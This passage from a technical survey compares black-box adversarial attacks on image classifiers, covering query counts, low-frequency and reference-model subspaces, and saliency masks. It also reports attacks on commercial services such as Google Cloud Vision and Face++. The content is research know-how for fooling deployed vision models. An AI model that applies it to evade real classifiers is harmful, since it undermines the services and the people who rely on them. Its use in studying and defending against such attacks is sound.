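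The cosine version's median query count is 38% lower than the pixel version's in untargeted attacks and 31% lower in targeted ones, but its success rate is also lower, by 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points respectively. Its average query count for targeted attacks is 12% higher, because a minority of images need very many queries. The cosine version is therefore the better choice when the typical image matters most, and the pixel version when the attack must succeed on every image.

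(The untargeted pixel average of 1,665 is the source of a figure that Dohmatob and colleagues cite as the number of coordinates SimBA changes. It counts queries. With steps of 0.2, an L2 norm of 3.98 corresponds to only about 400 changed coordinates.)

Guo, Gardner and colleagues also found that 98% of the cosine waves they sampled lowered the model's confidence, either when added to the image or when subtracted from it, compared with 73% of the single pixels. In an exactly linear model, practically every direction would do so. The difference is consistent with the earlier point that curvature matters less where the slope is steeper.

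On CIFAR-10, the cosine version did not reduce the number of queries. Both versions always succeeded, with a median of 297 queries for the pixel version and 312 for the cosine version. Guo, Gardner and colleagues attribute this to the smaller images. A 32 by 32 image is already low-resolution, so shrinking the search space further helps less.

### QEBA's three subspaces

QEBA runs HopSkipJump in a subspace, and Li and colleagues tested three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions. The spatial version enlarges a 56 by 56 pattern by bilinear interpolation. The frequency version keeps the lowest quarter of the cosine frequencies along each axis. The third version uses the principal components of 280,000 gradients from reference models, so unlike the other two, it is not fixed in advance. The table gives the results for each subspace on 50 pairs of ImageNet images, at two error thresholds.

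| Mean squared error below | Queries | Full space | Spatial | Frequency | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

The spatial and frequency versions perform almost identically. Li and colleagues attribute this to both versions relying on neighbouring pixels having similar gradients. They suggest that the components did no better because 280,000 gradients are too few to find the best directions in a 150,528-dimensional space.

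That may be true, but the lag is small. The largest gap in the table, 32% against 20%, is a difference of six images out of 50, and it disappears by 20,000 queries. Li and colleagues' broader conjecture, that the best subspace depends on the dataset, the model and the attacker's goal, is harder to dispute but also harder to test. Their results do show that an attacker can do about as well by enlarging a small pattern as by collecting hundreds of thousands of gradients.

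### Compressed sensing and a probability-driven search

Compressed sensing is a method for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its components are zero. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, use it to derive an attack called PPBA. They assume that a good perturbation has few non-zero cosine weights, mostly at low frequencies. With a matrix $A$ that maps images to $m$ measurements, they look for a short code $z$ such that

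$$x + A^\top z$$

changes the label. They then build $A$ by choosing the low-frequency waves and discarding the rest. The entries of $z$ are simply the weights of those waves, so the subspace is essentially the one that Guo, Frank and Weinberger had used. Ordinary compressed sensing has to work out which components are non-zero, whereas PPBA decides this in advance. The theory supplies a motivation for the attack but does little work in it.

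The search method in PPBA is new. In each round, it changes every weight by $-\rho$, 0 or $+\rho$ and keeps the result if the loss falls. For every weight, it uses both successful and failed queries to track how often each of the three choices has coincided with a fall. It then picks the more successful choices more often in later rounds.

With a limit of 2,000 queries and an L2 budget of 5, PPBA succeeded on 84.8% of images against ResNet-50, 90.3% against VGG-16 and 65.3% against Inception v3. The cosine version of SimBA succeeded on 87.0%, 88.5% and 61.2%. PPBA used 11% to 24% fewer queries on average, including failed attacks. When it chose steps uniformly at random in the same subspace, its success rate fell by only about two or three percentage points, so the learned probabilities mainly reduce the number of queries.

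The same projection also improved other attacks. On ResNet-50, it raised the success rate of NES from 52.0% to 79.2%, while a random projection gave no gain. It also raised the success rate of the bandit attack without tiling from 54.1% to 78.3%. With its own tiling, which uses 7,500 dimensions, the bandit attack reached 74.7%. On the other two networks, the success rates with tiling and with the cosine projection were within a percentage point of each other, which again suggests that how the attacker smooths the perturbation hardly matters.

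One of the paper's checks is misleading. A white-box attack succeeded on every image with and without the restriction, but the restricted perturbations were about half as long or shorter, with an average L2 norm of 2.06 instead of 4.03 on ResNet-50. Restricting the search cannot make the shortest successful perturbation any shorter, so the unrestricted attack evidently did not find it. In Guo, Frank and Weinberger's tests, restriction made the perturbation longer, although Li, Ji and colleagues call the two results consistent.

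PPBA also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service. It removed the top three labels from 84% of 50 images, with an average of 314 queries per success. At Google's price at the time, $1.50 per 1,000 images, each success cost about 47 cents. The L-infinity budget was 16/255, which is large enough for smooth patterns to be plainly visible.

### Bayesian optimisation with fewer than 1,000 queries

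Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next query. It suits problems that allow few queries, but it becomes slow and ineffective in high dimensions. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) made it practical for ImageNet by searching a small subspace, with 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 dimensions in one example. The paper used low-frequency waves for L2 attacks and enlarged blocks for L-infinity attacks. Blocks probably suit the L-infinity norm because they can change every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, while a wave reaches that maximum only at its peaks.

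The statistical model is a Gaussian process, which gives every untried perturbation a predicted value and an uncertainty. The attack then queries the perturbation with the largest expected improvement over the best value so far. It uses only labels, scoring a query as 0 if the label changes and −1 if it doesn't.

Shukla and colleagues report success rates 2 to 10 times as high as those of earlier attacks, with 10 to 20 times fewer queries, under a limit of 1,000 queries per image. This is a little surprising, because every query before the first success returns the same value, −1, so the attack's model has no slope to follow. It can only steer the search away from perturbations that have already failed. The attack is therefore closer to an evenly spread search than to an optimisation, and its success suggests that large, smooth perturbations work fairly often throughout the search space.

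The comparison also favours an attack designed for small query budgets. Many label-only attacks start with a large perturbation and use thousands of queries to shrink it, so a limit of 1,000 stops them before they finish.

### Choosing the dimension

In PPBA's tests on 100 images, the attack often failed with too few dimensions and wasted queries with too many. Li, Ji and colleagues chose the number by experiment, settling on 1,500 dimensions for ResNet-50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception v3. They mention a theorem about how many dimensions are needed to preserve the distances between points, but it doesn't establish how much of a model's gradient a subspace contains.

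The best size should grow with the number of queries, since a larger budget lets the attacker measure more directions before reaching the ceiling of the subspace. The sizes used on ImageNet roughly follow this pattern:

| Attack | Queries per image | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues' example | up to 1,000 | 972 |
| PPBA | up to 2,000 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| QEBA | up to 20,000 | 9,408 |
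| Low-frequency NES | up to 100,000 | 37,632 |

These attacks have different goals, and not all the sizes were carefully tuned. Guo, Frank and Weinberger found that the size made little difference for NES and chose it for simplicity.

Their Boundary Attack was more sensitive to the number of frequencies. With more frequencies, the error fell quickly for the first 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while with fewer it fell more slowly but ended up lower. If using fewer frequencies only limited the best solution available, the smaller subspace should have stalled first. Perhaps useful random steps become so rare near the end of the attack that the proportion of good directions matters more than the best solution available.

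*You Only Query Once* presents an attack that searches for a universal perturbation and queries each image only once or twice, so that a defender cannot spot the attack from a run of near-identical images. It fills the image with copies of a small patch instead of enlarging one pattern. According to the paper, a smaller patch is easier to optimise but makes the perturbation's structure more rigid. The best size depended on the attack's goal. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet worked best with patches of 3 by 3 pixels at one query per image and 8 by 8 at two, which fooled ResNet-50 on 67% and 71% of images respectively. Targeted attacks generally failed with small patches and needed 20 by 20 or 32 by 32 pixels.

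Tiling a 3×3 colour patch across an image gives a 27-dimensional space of perturbations. Because the patch repeats every three pixels, it can produce only fine texture, apart from a uniform change of colour. Smoothness is therefore not the only property that makes a small subspace useful, at least for universal perturbations with an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

### Progressive scaling

Zhang and colleagues' attack, PSBA, is another version of HopSkipJump, with a procedure for choosing the dimension before the main attack. It starts with 7 by 7 patterns, attacks ten pairs of images for ten steps with 100 sampled directions each, and records the average distance from the target images. It then doubles the side length of the pattern and repeats the test. When the distance stops falling, it goes back to the previous size and uses that for every image in the main attack.

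They support this with a lower bound on the cosine between the estimated and true gradients. In the linear case, it has the form

$$a_k\left(1 - C k^2 \ln\frac{k}{p}\right)$$

where $a_k$ is the alignment of a $k$-dimensional subspace, $p$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $C$ is a constant. A larger $k$ raises $a_k$, which cannot exceed 1, but it also increases the penalty in the brackets, which has no limit. The bound must therefore peak somewhere. At realistic sizes, however, it is useless as an estimate. With 100 queries and 2,352 equally sampled dimensions, it is far below zero, so the argument shows that the bound has a best size without showing where the attack's best size lies.

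The procedure chose 28 by 28 on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. On ImageNet, this matches the peak in Guo, Frank and Weinberger's test with random noise. On MNIST, the choice may only reflect the pictures' original size, which was 28 by 28 before Zhang and colleagues enlarged them.

The best size also depends on the attack. For a baseline evolutionary attack, it ranged from 30 by 30 to 112 by 112, with the largest on CelebA. PSBA did best with 56 by 56 against the commercial face-recognition service Face++.

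With 2,000 queries, PSBA succeeded on 90% of CelebA pairs against a ResNet-18, compared with 80% for QEBA's spatial version. On ImageNet, both reached 54% and HopSkipJump reached 24%, although the error threshold of 0.01 was very loose. PSBA also produces its patterns with a neural network trained on other models' gradients, so its gain on CelebA may not come from the choice of size.

Choosing the 28 by 28 size requires testing four sizes on ten pairs, which takes at least 40,000 queries to the target model. Spread over the 50 pairs in each test, that would add at least 800 queries to each attack. The extra queries are negligible when attacking thousands of images but prohibitive when attacking only one.

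### Use since 2021

These query counts date from 2018 to 2021, and the networks named in the experiments are all convolutional, so the savings may differ on vision transformers. The methods are still used for comparison. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, includes QEBA and PSBA. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes SimBA, with either pixels or cosines, as a strong baseline. Two newer attacks, by Ma and colleagues (2025) and Liu and colleagues (2026), take their directions from reference models instead of fixing them in advance.

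## Subspaces built from other models and auxiliary data

Low-frequency search directions work well against image classifiers in general, but they are not tailored to the particular model or image under attack. An attacker with a similar model can search along its gradients instead, and one without a suitable model can derive search directions from a collection of photographs. Both options take more preparation than enlarging a small noise pattern, so they are worthwhile only if they clearly outperform smooth noise.

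### Random subspaces on CIFAR-10

In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang first tested whether a smaller space helps by itself, without borrowing anything from other models. They attacked a wide residual network, a ResNet with more channels per layer, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each image they drew a set of random perpendicular directions, restricted the bandit attack's gradient estimates to the span of those directions, and allowed 2,000 queries. Using more than about 500 of the 3,072 dimensions barely changed the failure rate or the query counts. With 2,000 dimensions, about 10% of attacks failed, roughly as many as in the full space.

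They took this as evidence that the problem has a lower intrinsic dimension than the image, but the query limit explains the result at least as well. The bandit attack uses two queries per direction, so it could try at most 1,000 directions. In their main test on the same network, the median successful bandit attack used 266 queries, or 133 directions. A random subspace makes no difference until an attack starts to exhaust it, and 133 directions are far too few to exhaust 500 dimensions. With a higher query limit, the curve would probably flatten later.

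### Gradients from reference models

Yan and colleagues then replaced the random directions with gradients from up to nine reference models. These subspaces held more of the target's gradient than random ones of the same size, and attacks in them failed less often. The full attack keeps a running estimate of the target's gradient and repeats four steps:

1. Pick one reference model at random and compute the gradient of its loss at the current image.
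2. Make two variants of the running estimate, one with a little of this gradient added and one with the same amount subtracted. Query the target a short distance along each.
3. Shift the estimate towards the variant that gave the higher loss, in proportion to the difference.
4. Move every pixel up or down by a fixed amount according to the sign of the estimate, and clip the result to the budget.

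The reference models supply only candidate directions, and the target model's scores determine the sign and weight of each. The attack computes a new gradient at every step, so it does not stay in one subspace.

Five reference models give at most five gradient directions for any one image, and the search cannot follow the part of the target's gradient that lies outside them. Adding random directions did not help much. Yan and colleagues instead used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, so that one model gives a different gradient each time. They started with 5% of units off and raised the share by one percentage point per iteration, up to 50%.

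Dropout helped most when the reference models were poor. With models trained on only 2,000 images, it cut failures on CIFAR-10 from 9.6% to 0.3% and mean queries from 519 to 392. With models trained on the target's 50,000 training images, failures fell from 1.4% to 0.2%, but mean queries rose from 59 to 111, because the extra exploration is wasted when the search directions are already good. With dropout, a single VGG-19 had 0.6% failures and averaged 400 queries, nearly matching all five networks together.

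On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues used three ResNets trained on 75,000 images from outside the target's training set. The table shows results for two versions of Inception-v3, one adversarially trained, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Mean queries, ordinary | Failures, ordinary | Mean queries, adversarially trained | Failures, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
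| NES | 1,427 | 19.3% | 1,445 | 30.5% |
| Bandits | 887 | 4.2% | 931 | 3.2% |
| Subspace Attack | 462 | 1.1% | 607 | 2.6% |

The means cover only successful attacks, which makes NES look better than it is. The bandit attack in this comparison already worked at 50 by 50 pixels, or 7,500 dimensions, so the last two rows compare two ways of narrowing the search. The reference gradients roughly halved the number of queries still needed after smoothing. The advantage was smaller against the adversarially trained network, perhaps because the reference models had ordinary training and their gradients were less similar to the target's.

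### More directions from the same model

A reference model can supply directions other than its loss gradient. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, by Zhou, Cui and colleagues, takes them from the model's representation layer, the list of features it computes before choosing a class. The Jacobian of that layer has one gradient per feature, and its leading right singular vectors are the changes to the image that move the features most. Khrulkov and Oseledets had used such vectors for universal perturbations. The Eigen Attack computes them at the current image, tries a step along each as SimBA does, then recomputes them. It does not use the reference model's classes, so the target can have entirely different labels.

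With ResNet-18 as the reference model and ResNet-50 as the target, the Eigen Attack needed an average of 518 queries per ImageNet image, counting failed attacks, while the cosine version of SimBA needed 933. Both succeeded on 98.6% of images, but the Eigen Attack's perturbations were 17% larger in norm. A variant that followed the gradients of randomly chosen features needed 843 queries, so most of the reduction came from choosing the strongest directions. When the target was trained on 1,000 other classes from a different dataset, the difference was smaller, with the Eigen Attack needing 861 queries and SimBA 1,068.

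*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) presents GFCS, an attack that first steps along the reference model's loss gradient for as long as that raises the target's loss. When this fails, the attack tries random combinations of the gradients of all 1,000 class scores until one raises the loss, and then returns to the loss gradient. With ResNet-152 as the reference and an L2 budget of 12.27, GFCS fooled VGG-16 on 99.9% of 2,000 images, with a median of six queries.

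Without the fallback, the success rate was 59% with one reference model. One well-chosen direction is often enough, but when it fails, more queries along it don't help. Using four reference models raised the rate to 98.7%, also without the fallback.

In *Consistency-Sensitivity Guided Ensemble Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in Low-Dimensional Spaces*, Yuan and He adjust the reference models during the attack. They perturb a random 15% of the blocks in a 16 by 16 grid, and use the target's scores both to retrain three reference networks and to fit a weighted sum of them. A final stage goes through the blocks and flips the sign of the perturbation wherever that helps. The search is low-dimensional only in the blocks and the mixing weights, because retraining also adjusts the networks' own weights.

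On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the attack succeeded on every image, with a mean of 74 queries. Perturbations built on the fitted ensemble succeeded on 91% of images before the block stage. The ImageNet comparison is less reliable. Its figures for NES, bandits and Subspace Attack are identical to those Yan and colleagues published, which used a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. Yuan and He gave their own attack a perturbation budget of 16/255, or about 0.063, and at most 1,500 queries. The larger budget makes success easier, and the lower query cap keeps long runs out of the average.

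### One subspace for every image

Computing new directions at every step requires a reference model throughout the attack. Building one subspace in advance and using it on every image takes less computation.

In *Spanning attack*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) build a subspace without a reference model. They compute an orthogonal basis for the span of 1,000 unlabelled photographs and draw an existing attack's random directions from it. The idea comes from their proof that, for two simpler kinds of classifier, the smallest adversarial perturbation is a weighted sum of training inputs. In a linear support vector machine, the shortest way across the boundary is along the weight vector, which is such a sum. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the boundaries lie halfway between training inputs, so the directions across them are differences between inputs.

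Wang and colleagues leave open whether anything similar holds for neural networks. Even if it did, it would exclude little on ImageNet, because the 1,281,167 training images far outnumber the 150,528 dimensions of one image and probably span the whole space. The theorem can't explain why 1,000 photographs would be enough.

They did help, however. On ResNet-50, the success rate of a score-based attack similar to NES rose from 97.1% to 99.1%, and its mean query count fell from 590 to 330. For Sign-OPT, a label-only attack, the mean fell from 2,392 to 1,053. Photographs from a different collection, Flickr8k, worked equally well.

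The gain formula for gradient estimates, $a^2 d/k$, implies that a 1.8-fold saving requires a subspace of this size to contain only about 1.2% of the gradient's squared norm, compared with 0.7% for a random subspace. This rough estimate suggests that the subspace spanned by the photographs contains very little of the gradient. The L2 budget of 12.27 allowed perturbations many times longer than the minimum.

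The most likely explanation is smoothness. Photographs vary mostly at low frequencies, so their span probably resembles a crude low-frequency subspace. Wang and colleagues found that the 800 directions along which the photographs varied least worked better than the 800 along which they varied most, taking an average of 299 queries rather than 354. They suggest this is because adversarial perturbations point away from the set of natural images. But the directions of greatest variation are probably also the smoothest, and the lowest frequencies were not the most effective in Guo, Frank and Weinberger's noise test either.

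Photographs are still useful when labelled data are scarce. Wang and colleagues adapted Subspace Attack by training its reference models on the same 1,000 images, with labels added. The attack succeeded on only 58.7% of images because the reference models were too poor.

Gradients reflect what a model responds to, so gradients collected in advance should guide an attack better than photographs. Lord and colleagues computed gradients at many images, extracted their principal components, and ran SimBA through those components in order. This worked better than using single pixels or the principal components of the images themselves, but generally no better than using cosine waves, and sometimes slightly worse. Li and colleagues had found much the same with HopSkipJump. They had expected the components to be fairly stable from one model to another. That may be true, but the stable part seems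 to be mostly smoothness, which an attacker can get without collecting gradients.

Lord and colleagues found GFCS far more efficient than any of these fixed bases. They conclude that the reference model's main contribution is local, meaning that it provides different search directions for each image.

### A decoder trained on filtered gradients

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published a more elaborate version of the shared subspace, in which a neural network replaces the principal components. The preparation happens once:

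1. Compute a reference model's gradients at about 9,000 auxiliary images. In most tests the model is DenseNet-121, a convolutional network.
2. Multiply each gradient by an attribution map, which scores how much each part of the image contributed to the model's output. This suppresses gradients in parts that hardly matter.
3. Train an autoencoder to compress and rebuild both the original and the filtered gradients.

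During the attack, decoded random codes replace the original attack's random noise. Nothing else about the attack changes, so the method works with most black-box attacks that estimate gradients from random directions.

The table shows the median L2 distortion for three label-only attacks, first with ordinary noise and then with decoded noise. CUB-200 is a collection of bird photographs.

| Target | Classes | HopSkipJump | RamBoAttack | Sign-OPT |
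|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1,000 | 1.63 → 1.07 | 1.88 → 1.10 | 5.57 → 1.71 |
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 1,000 | 2.05 → 1.40 | 2.05 → 1.32 | 5.32 → 2.46 |
| ResNet-50, CUB-200 | 200 | 2.64 → 0.82 | 2.53 → 1.04 | 3.05 → 0.55 |
| ResNet-34, Stanford Cars | 196 | 2.94 → 2.51 | 2.73 → 1.79 | 3.09 → 2.23 |

HopSkipJump's perturbations on the vision transformer became a third shorter, and the share of images fooled within a budget of 2 rose from 61% to 80%, even though the gradients came from a convolutional network. The choice of attribution method made little difference, as four methods gave medians between 1.07 and 1.12.

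Liu and colleagues ran each attack until it was close to convergence, so the original attacks had evidently stopped improving well short of the best solution. Sign-OPT on ImageNet, which had the most room to improve, gained the most.

**Mismatched data.** The auxiliary images need not resemble the target's. For a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on birds, ordinary HopSkipJump had a median distortion of 1.81. A decoder trained on gradients at ImageNet images reduced this to 0.58. Decoders trained on gradients at photographs of cars and at celebrity faces reduced it to 0.79 and 0.75, respectively, so faces gave about 86% of the improvement that ImageNet did. On the vision transformer, switching from ImageNet to Caltech-101, another collection of everyday objects, raised the median from 1.07 to 1.35, which removed half of the improvement. Small differences between these figures mean little, since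 each comes from about 100 images and a decoder trained with 3,000 images did slightly worse than one trained with 1,000.

**Defended models.** A bird classifier defended with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, had a median distortion of 2.95 under ordinary HopSkipJump and 0.88 with decoded noise. The undefended bird classifier in the table had a median distortion of 0.82, so the defence gave almost no protection against the stronger attack. This is odd for a model trained to resist perturbations of length 5, and may mean that this particular defence was weak. Decoded noise helped less against two ImageNet models trained to resist L-infinity perturbations. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack fell from 58% to about 47% on one and from 76% to about 59% on the other.

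Liu and colleagues also tried principal components in place of the autoencoder, and these did no better than ordinary noise. They conclude that gradients have nonlinear structure that a linear method misses. There are reasons to doubt this. In a score-based attack, the average estimate from random directions $u$ is

$$E\big[(\nabla L \cdot u)\,u\big] = E\big[u u^\top\big]\,\nabla L$$

so it depends on the decoder only through the matrix $E[uu^\top]$. A linear map from random codes could have the same matrix and would give the same estimate on average. The spread around that average could differ, and label-only attacks follow the formula only roughly, but nonlinearity is not obviously what helps.

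The linear baseline was also weak. It kept 9,024 components from gradients at 9,000 images. If each image contributed one gradient, the baseline kept every component, including noise.

The decoder's design may matter as much as its training. It starts from a small grid and doubles the grid's width and height four times, with convolutions in between, so its patterns are probably fairly smooth whatever it has learned. The good results with faces and cars fit that explanation. Liu and colleagues tested neither of the obvious controls, low-frequency noise and a decoder with random weights, so their results show that decoded noise works better than ordinary noise, but not that it works better than enlarging a random pattern.

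### What the low-rank argument establishes

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for their results, namely that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank. Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian of a model's class scores, with one row for each of $C$ classes. If the scores are linear near $x$, the shortest perturbation that lifts class $\hat k$ level with the correct class $y$ is

$$\delta^* = \frac{m}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad w = J_{\hat k}(x) - J_y(x)$$

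where $m$ is the gap between the two scores. Since $w$ is the difference between two rows, $\delta^*$ lies in the row space of the Jacobian, which has at most $C$ dimensions. Each gradient in an iterative attack likewise lies in the row space at that step's image.

All of this is correct, but it applies only to one step on one image. Any single vector lies in a one-dimensional space, so it is unsurprising that one gradient lies in a small subspace. A decoder can serve every image only if the row spaces at different images largely overlap, which the proof does not address. On ImageNet, the row spaces at just 151 images could together span all 150,528 dimensions.

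An invented example shows how much the two claims differ. Suppose that, for $d$ images, the gradient at the $i$-th image points along the $i$-th coordinate. Each gradient then lies in its own one-dimensional space, but any shared subspace of $k$ dimensions captures an average of exactly $k/d$ of the squared gradient norm, no more than a random subspace would.

The number of classes also doesn't predict the size of the gains. The bird and car datasets have 200 and 196 classes, but decoded noise shortened HopSkipJump's perturbations by 69% on birds and 15% on cars. On the two ImageNet models, with 1,000 classes, it shortened them by about a third.

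Liu and colleagues' rank experiments instead measure how well a single perturbation compresses. They treated each colour channel of a picture as a 224 by 224 matrix and computed its singular values. When they rebuilt perturbations from the largest 20% of singular values, the median L2 norm was 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the originals. So a single perturbation compresses reasonably well, although a rank-45 matrix still takes about 18,000 numbers to specify, compared with 50,176 for the full matrix.

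This matrix rank does not limit the dimension that many perturbations span together. Changing one pixel gives a matrix of rank 1, but the 50,176 different single-pixel changes together span every possible pattern in the channel. A matrix of random noise almost certainly has full rank, 224, but if an attacker added the same matrix to every image, the perturbations would span only one dimension. Low matrix rank therefore does not justify searching one small subspace for all images, though it would justify storing each perturbation more compactly, which is one of the uses Liu and colleagues suggest for adversarial training.

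A direct test would compute the target's gradients at many new images and measure how much of each lies in the shared subspace. Yan and colleagues made that measurement for their reference gradients, but Liu and colleagues report only the outcomes of attacks. Those outcomes make some overlap between images very likely, but they don't show how large it is or whether smoothness alone explains it.

### Information or dimension

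A subspace from a reference model has fewer dimensions than the full space and reflects what some model responds to. Random subspaces only reduce the number of dimensions. Yan and colleagues found no gain from them, and Wang and colleagues found a slight loss. When they replaced their photographs with random noise images, so that the subspace kept its size but held no information, the attack had a success rate of 96.0% and a mean query count of 654, compared with 97.1% and 590 for the full-space attack.

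Zhou and colleagues varied only the second in an experiment. They used a copy of the target, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, as the reference model and set a growing share of its weights to zero at random. To gauge how much useful information the damaged network retained, they retrained its final layer and measured its accuracy.

| Weights kept | Accuracy | Mean queries | Mean L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 88 | 0.45 |
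| 80% | 78% | 130 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 69% | 195 | 0.56 |
| 60% | 35% | 382 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 28% | 700 | 0.95 |
| SimBA with cosines | – | 440 | 0.58 |

In every row, the attack followed the strongest singular vectors of its reference network, but the number of queries grew eightfold as the network's accuracy fell. At 50% accuracy, the attack did clearly worse than it did using cosine waves, which need no reference model. With a network of only 69% accuracy, it still needed less than half as many queries as with cosine waves.

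Attackers can also use the information without reducing the dimension. Brunner and colleagues bias random steps towards a reference gradient but still search the full space, and they report that this works even with reference models "too weak for direct transfer attacks". Lord and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison between two score-based attacks with the same reference model and settings. P-RGF samples the full space but biases its random directions towards the reference model's loss gradient, while ODS-RGF draws all its directions from the 1,000-dimensional row space. Both succeeded on at least 99% of images, and the table gives their median query counts.

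| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full space, tilted towards the reference gradient | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| Row space only | 44 | 33 | 77 |

Reducing the search space from at least 150,528 dimensions to 1,000 made little difference on two networks and doubled the number of queries on the third. The row-space attack had looked much better in earlier work, mostly because its default settings were better. With its original settings, P-RGF needed 128 queries on VGG-16 instead of 48.

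Step size had an even larger effect. Lord and colleagues made the steps ten times longer in a version of SimBA that draws its directions from the row space. The median number of queries on VGG-16 fell from 117 to 15, with the same reference model and subspace.

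## Saliency and attention maps as guides to where an image is changed

Attackers can use reference models to choose where to change an image as well as in which direction. Many attacks that use them this way are described as attention-guided, but "attention" can mean either a heat map that highlights the parts of an image that led to a model's answer or the attention weights that a transformer computes as it runs.

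### Heat maps and attention weights

The simplest heat map, gradient saliency, shows how steeply the class score changes with each pixel. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarser map for convolutional networks. These networks turn an image into a stack of small grids, called channels, which respond to different visual patterns. Grad-CAM takes the channels $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and weights each one by the average gradient of the class score $y$ over its $n$ cells:

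$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU keeps only the areas that contribute positively to the class score. For a ResNet-50 with 224 by 224 inputs, the map $M$ has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. An older method, class activation mapping, gives similar maps but works only with a particular type of final layer.

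A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers. In every layer, tokens draw information from one another. If a token has the query vector $q$ and patch $i$ has the key vector $k_i$, the token's attention to that patch is

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}$$

where $m$ is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to 1. A network has many layers, each with several sets of weights called heads, so there are many ways to turn them into one map. Some attacks use the attention of the class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. Others add up the attention that each patch receives from all tokens, or use the attention that a captioning model's words pay to each patch.

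### Masks, weights and orders

An attacker can turn a saliency or attention map into a hard mask by allowing changes only where the map exceeds a threshold. The map can also supply weights that make some parts of the image count for more in the loss, or an order in which to update regions. Only the mask shrinks the search space, because positive weights and an order that eventually covers the whole image still allow every part to change.

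In a linear model with an L-infinity budget, a random mask that covers 35% of the image gives the attacker about 35% of the effect of a full-space attack. The best mask of that size contains the coordinates where the gradient is largest in absolute value. An attention map is therefore useful if it beats a random mask of equal area, and if the model is close to linear, the map can at most match a mask of that area built from the target's own gradient. A fair test would compare the map with both masks.

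### Masks and patches on image classifiers

The Jacobian saliency map attack, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), builds its map directly from gradients. To push an image towards class $t$, it scores each pixel by

$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Big|\sum_{j \neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|$$

where $F_j$ is the model's output for class $j$. The score is zero if raising the pixel would lower the target's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. The attack changes the highest-scoring pixel, recomputes the map and repeats. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), gives its success rate as 97% with changes to 4.02% of the input features, or about 32 pixels in a 784-pixel digit. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) treats the map as an interchangeable part of an attack and includes an identity map, which leaves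 the gradient as it is. Swapping one for the other isolates what the map contributes.

Black-box attackers cannot compute this map. Brunner and colleagues suggested concentrating black-box perturbations on the target class's most salient features, but left the idea for future work. *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used a separate network trained to find the objects that stand out in a picture. Its mask keeps every pixel the network scores at 0.1 or more, about 35% of the image on average. The paper added this mask to two existing score-based attacks on Inception v3, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

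| Attack | Success, 3,000 queries | Success, 30,000 queries | L2 norm, 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, whole image | 98.3% | 99.8% | 25.3 |
| Square Attack, masked | 87.5% | 96.4% | 14.7 |
| Parsimonious Attack, whole image | 92.4% | 99.8% | 22.2 |
| Parsimonious Attack, masked | 88.9% | 99.2% | 13.5 |

The mask lowered the success rate in every case, so any benefit must come from making the changes harder to see. The L2 norm is smaller mostly because the mask leaves less area to change. These attacks change nearly every permitted value by the full 0.05, so the norm grows with the square root of the area, and limiting changes to any 35% of the image would cut it by about 40%. Dai and colleagues also used a measure of visible distortion with a threshold below which people can hardly see the change. At 3,000 queries, the mask raised the share of images on which Square Attack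 succeeded below this threshold from 2.7% to 20.3%, but lowered it for Parsimonious Attack from 14.7% to 11.4%.

Their own attack searches within the mask more sparingly. It tries raising and lowering the pixel values in 16-by-16 blocks, splits the most effective block into smaller ones, and repeats until nothing improves, usually changing only 3% to 4% of the pixels. On 1,000 images, it succeeded 93.6% of the time with an average of 1,958 queries. Without the mask, it succeeded 95.5% of the time but averaged 2,563 queries. Outside the mask, it succeeded only 78.2% of the time and averaged 3,128 queries, even though that area is nearly twice as large as the mask, so location clearly matters. But Dai and colleagues did not test random masks of equal area. Most of these would overlap the main object and might do nearly as well, especially since *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for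 Deep Networks* (2016) found that a few random trials were often enough on low-resolution images.

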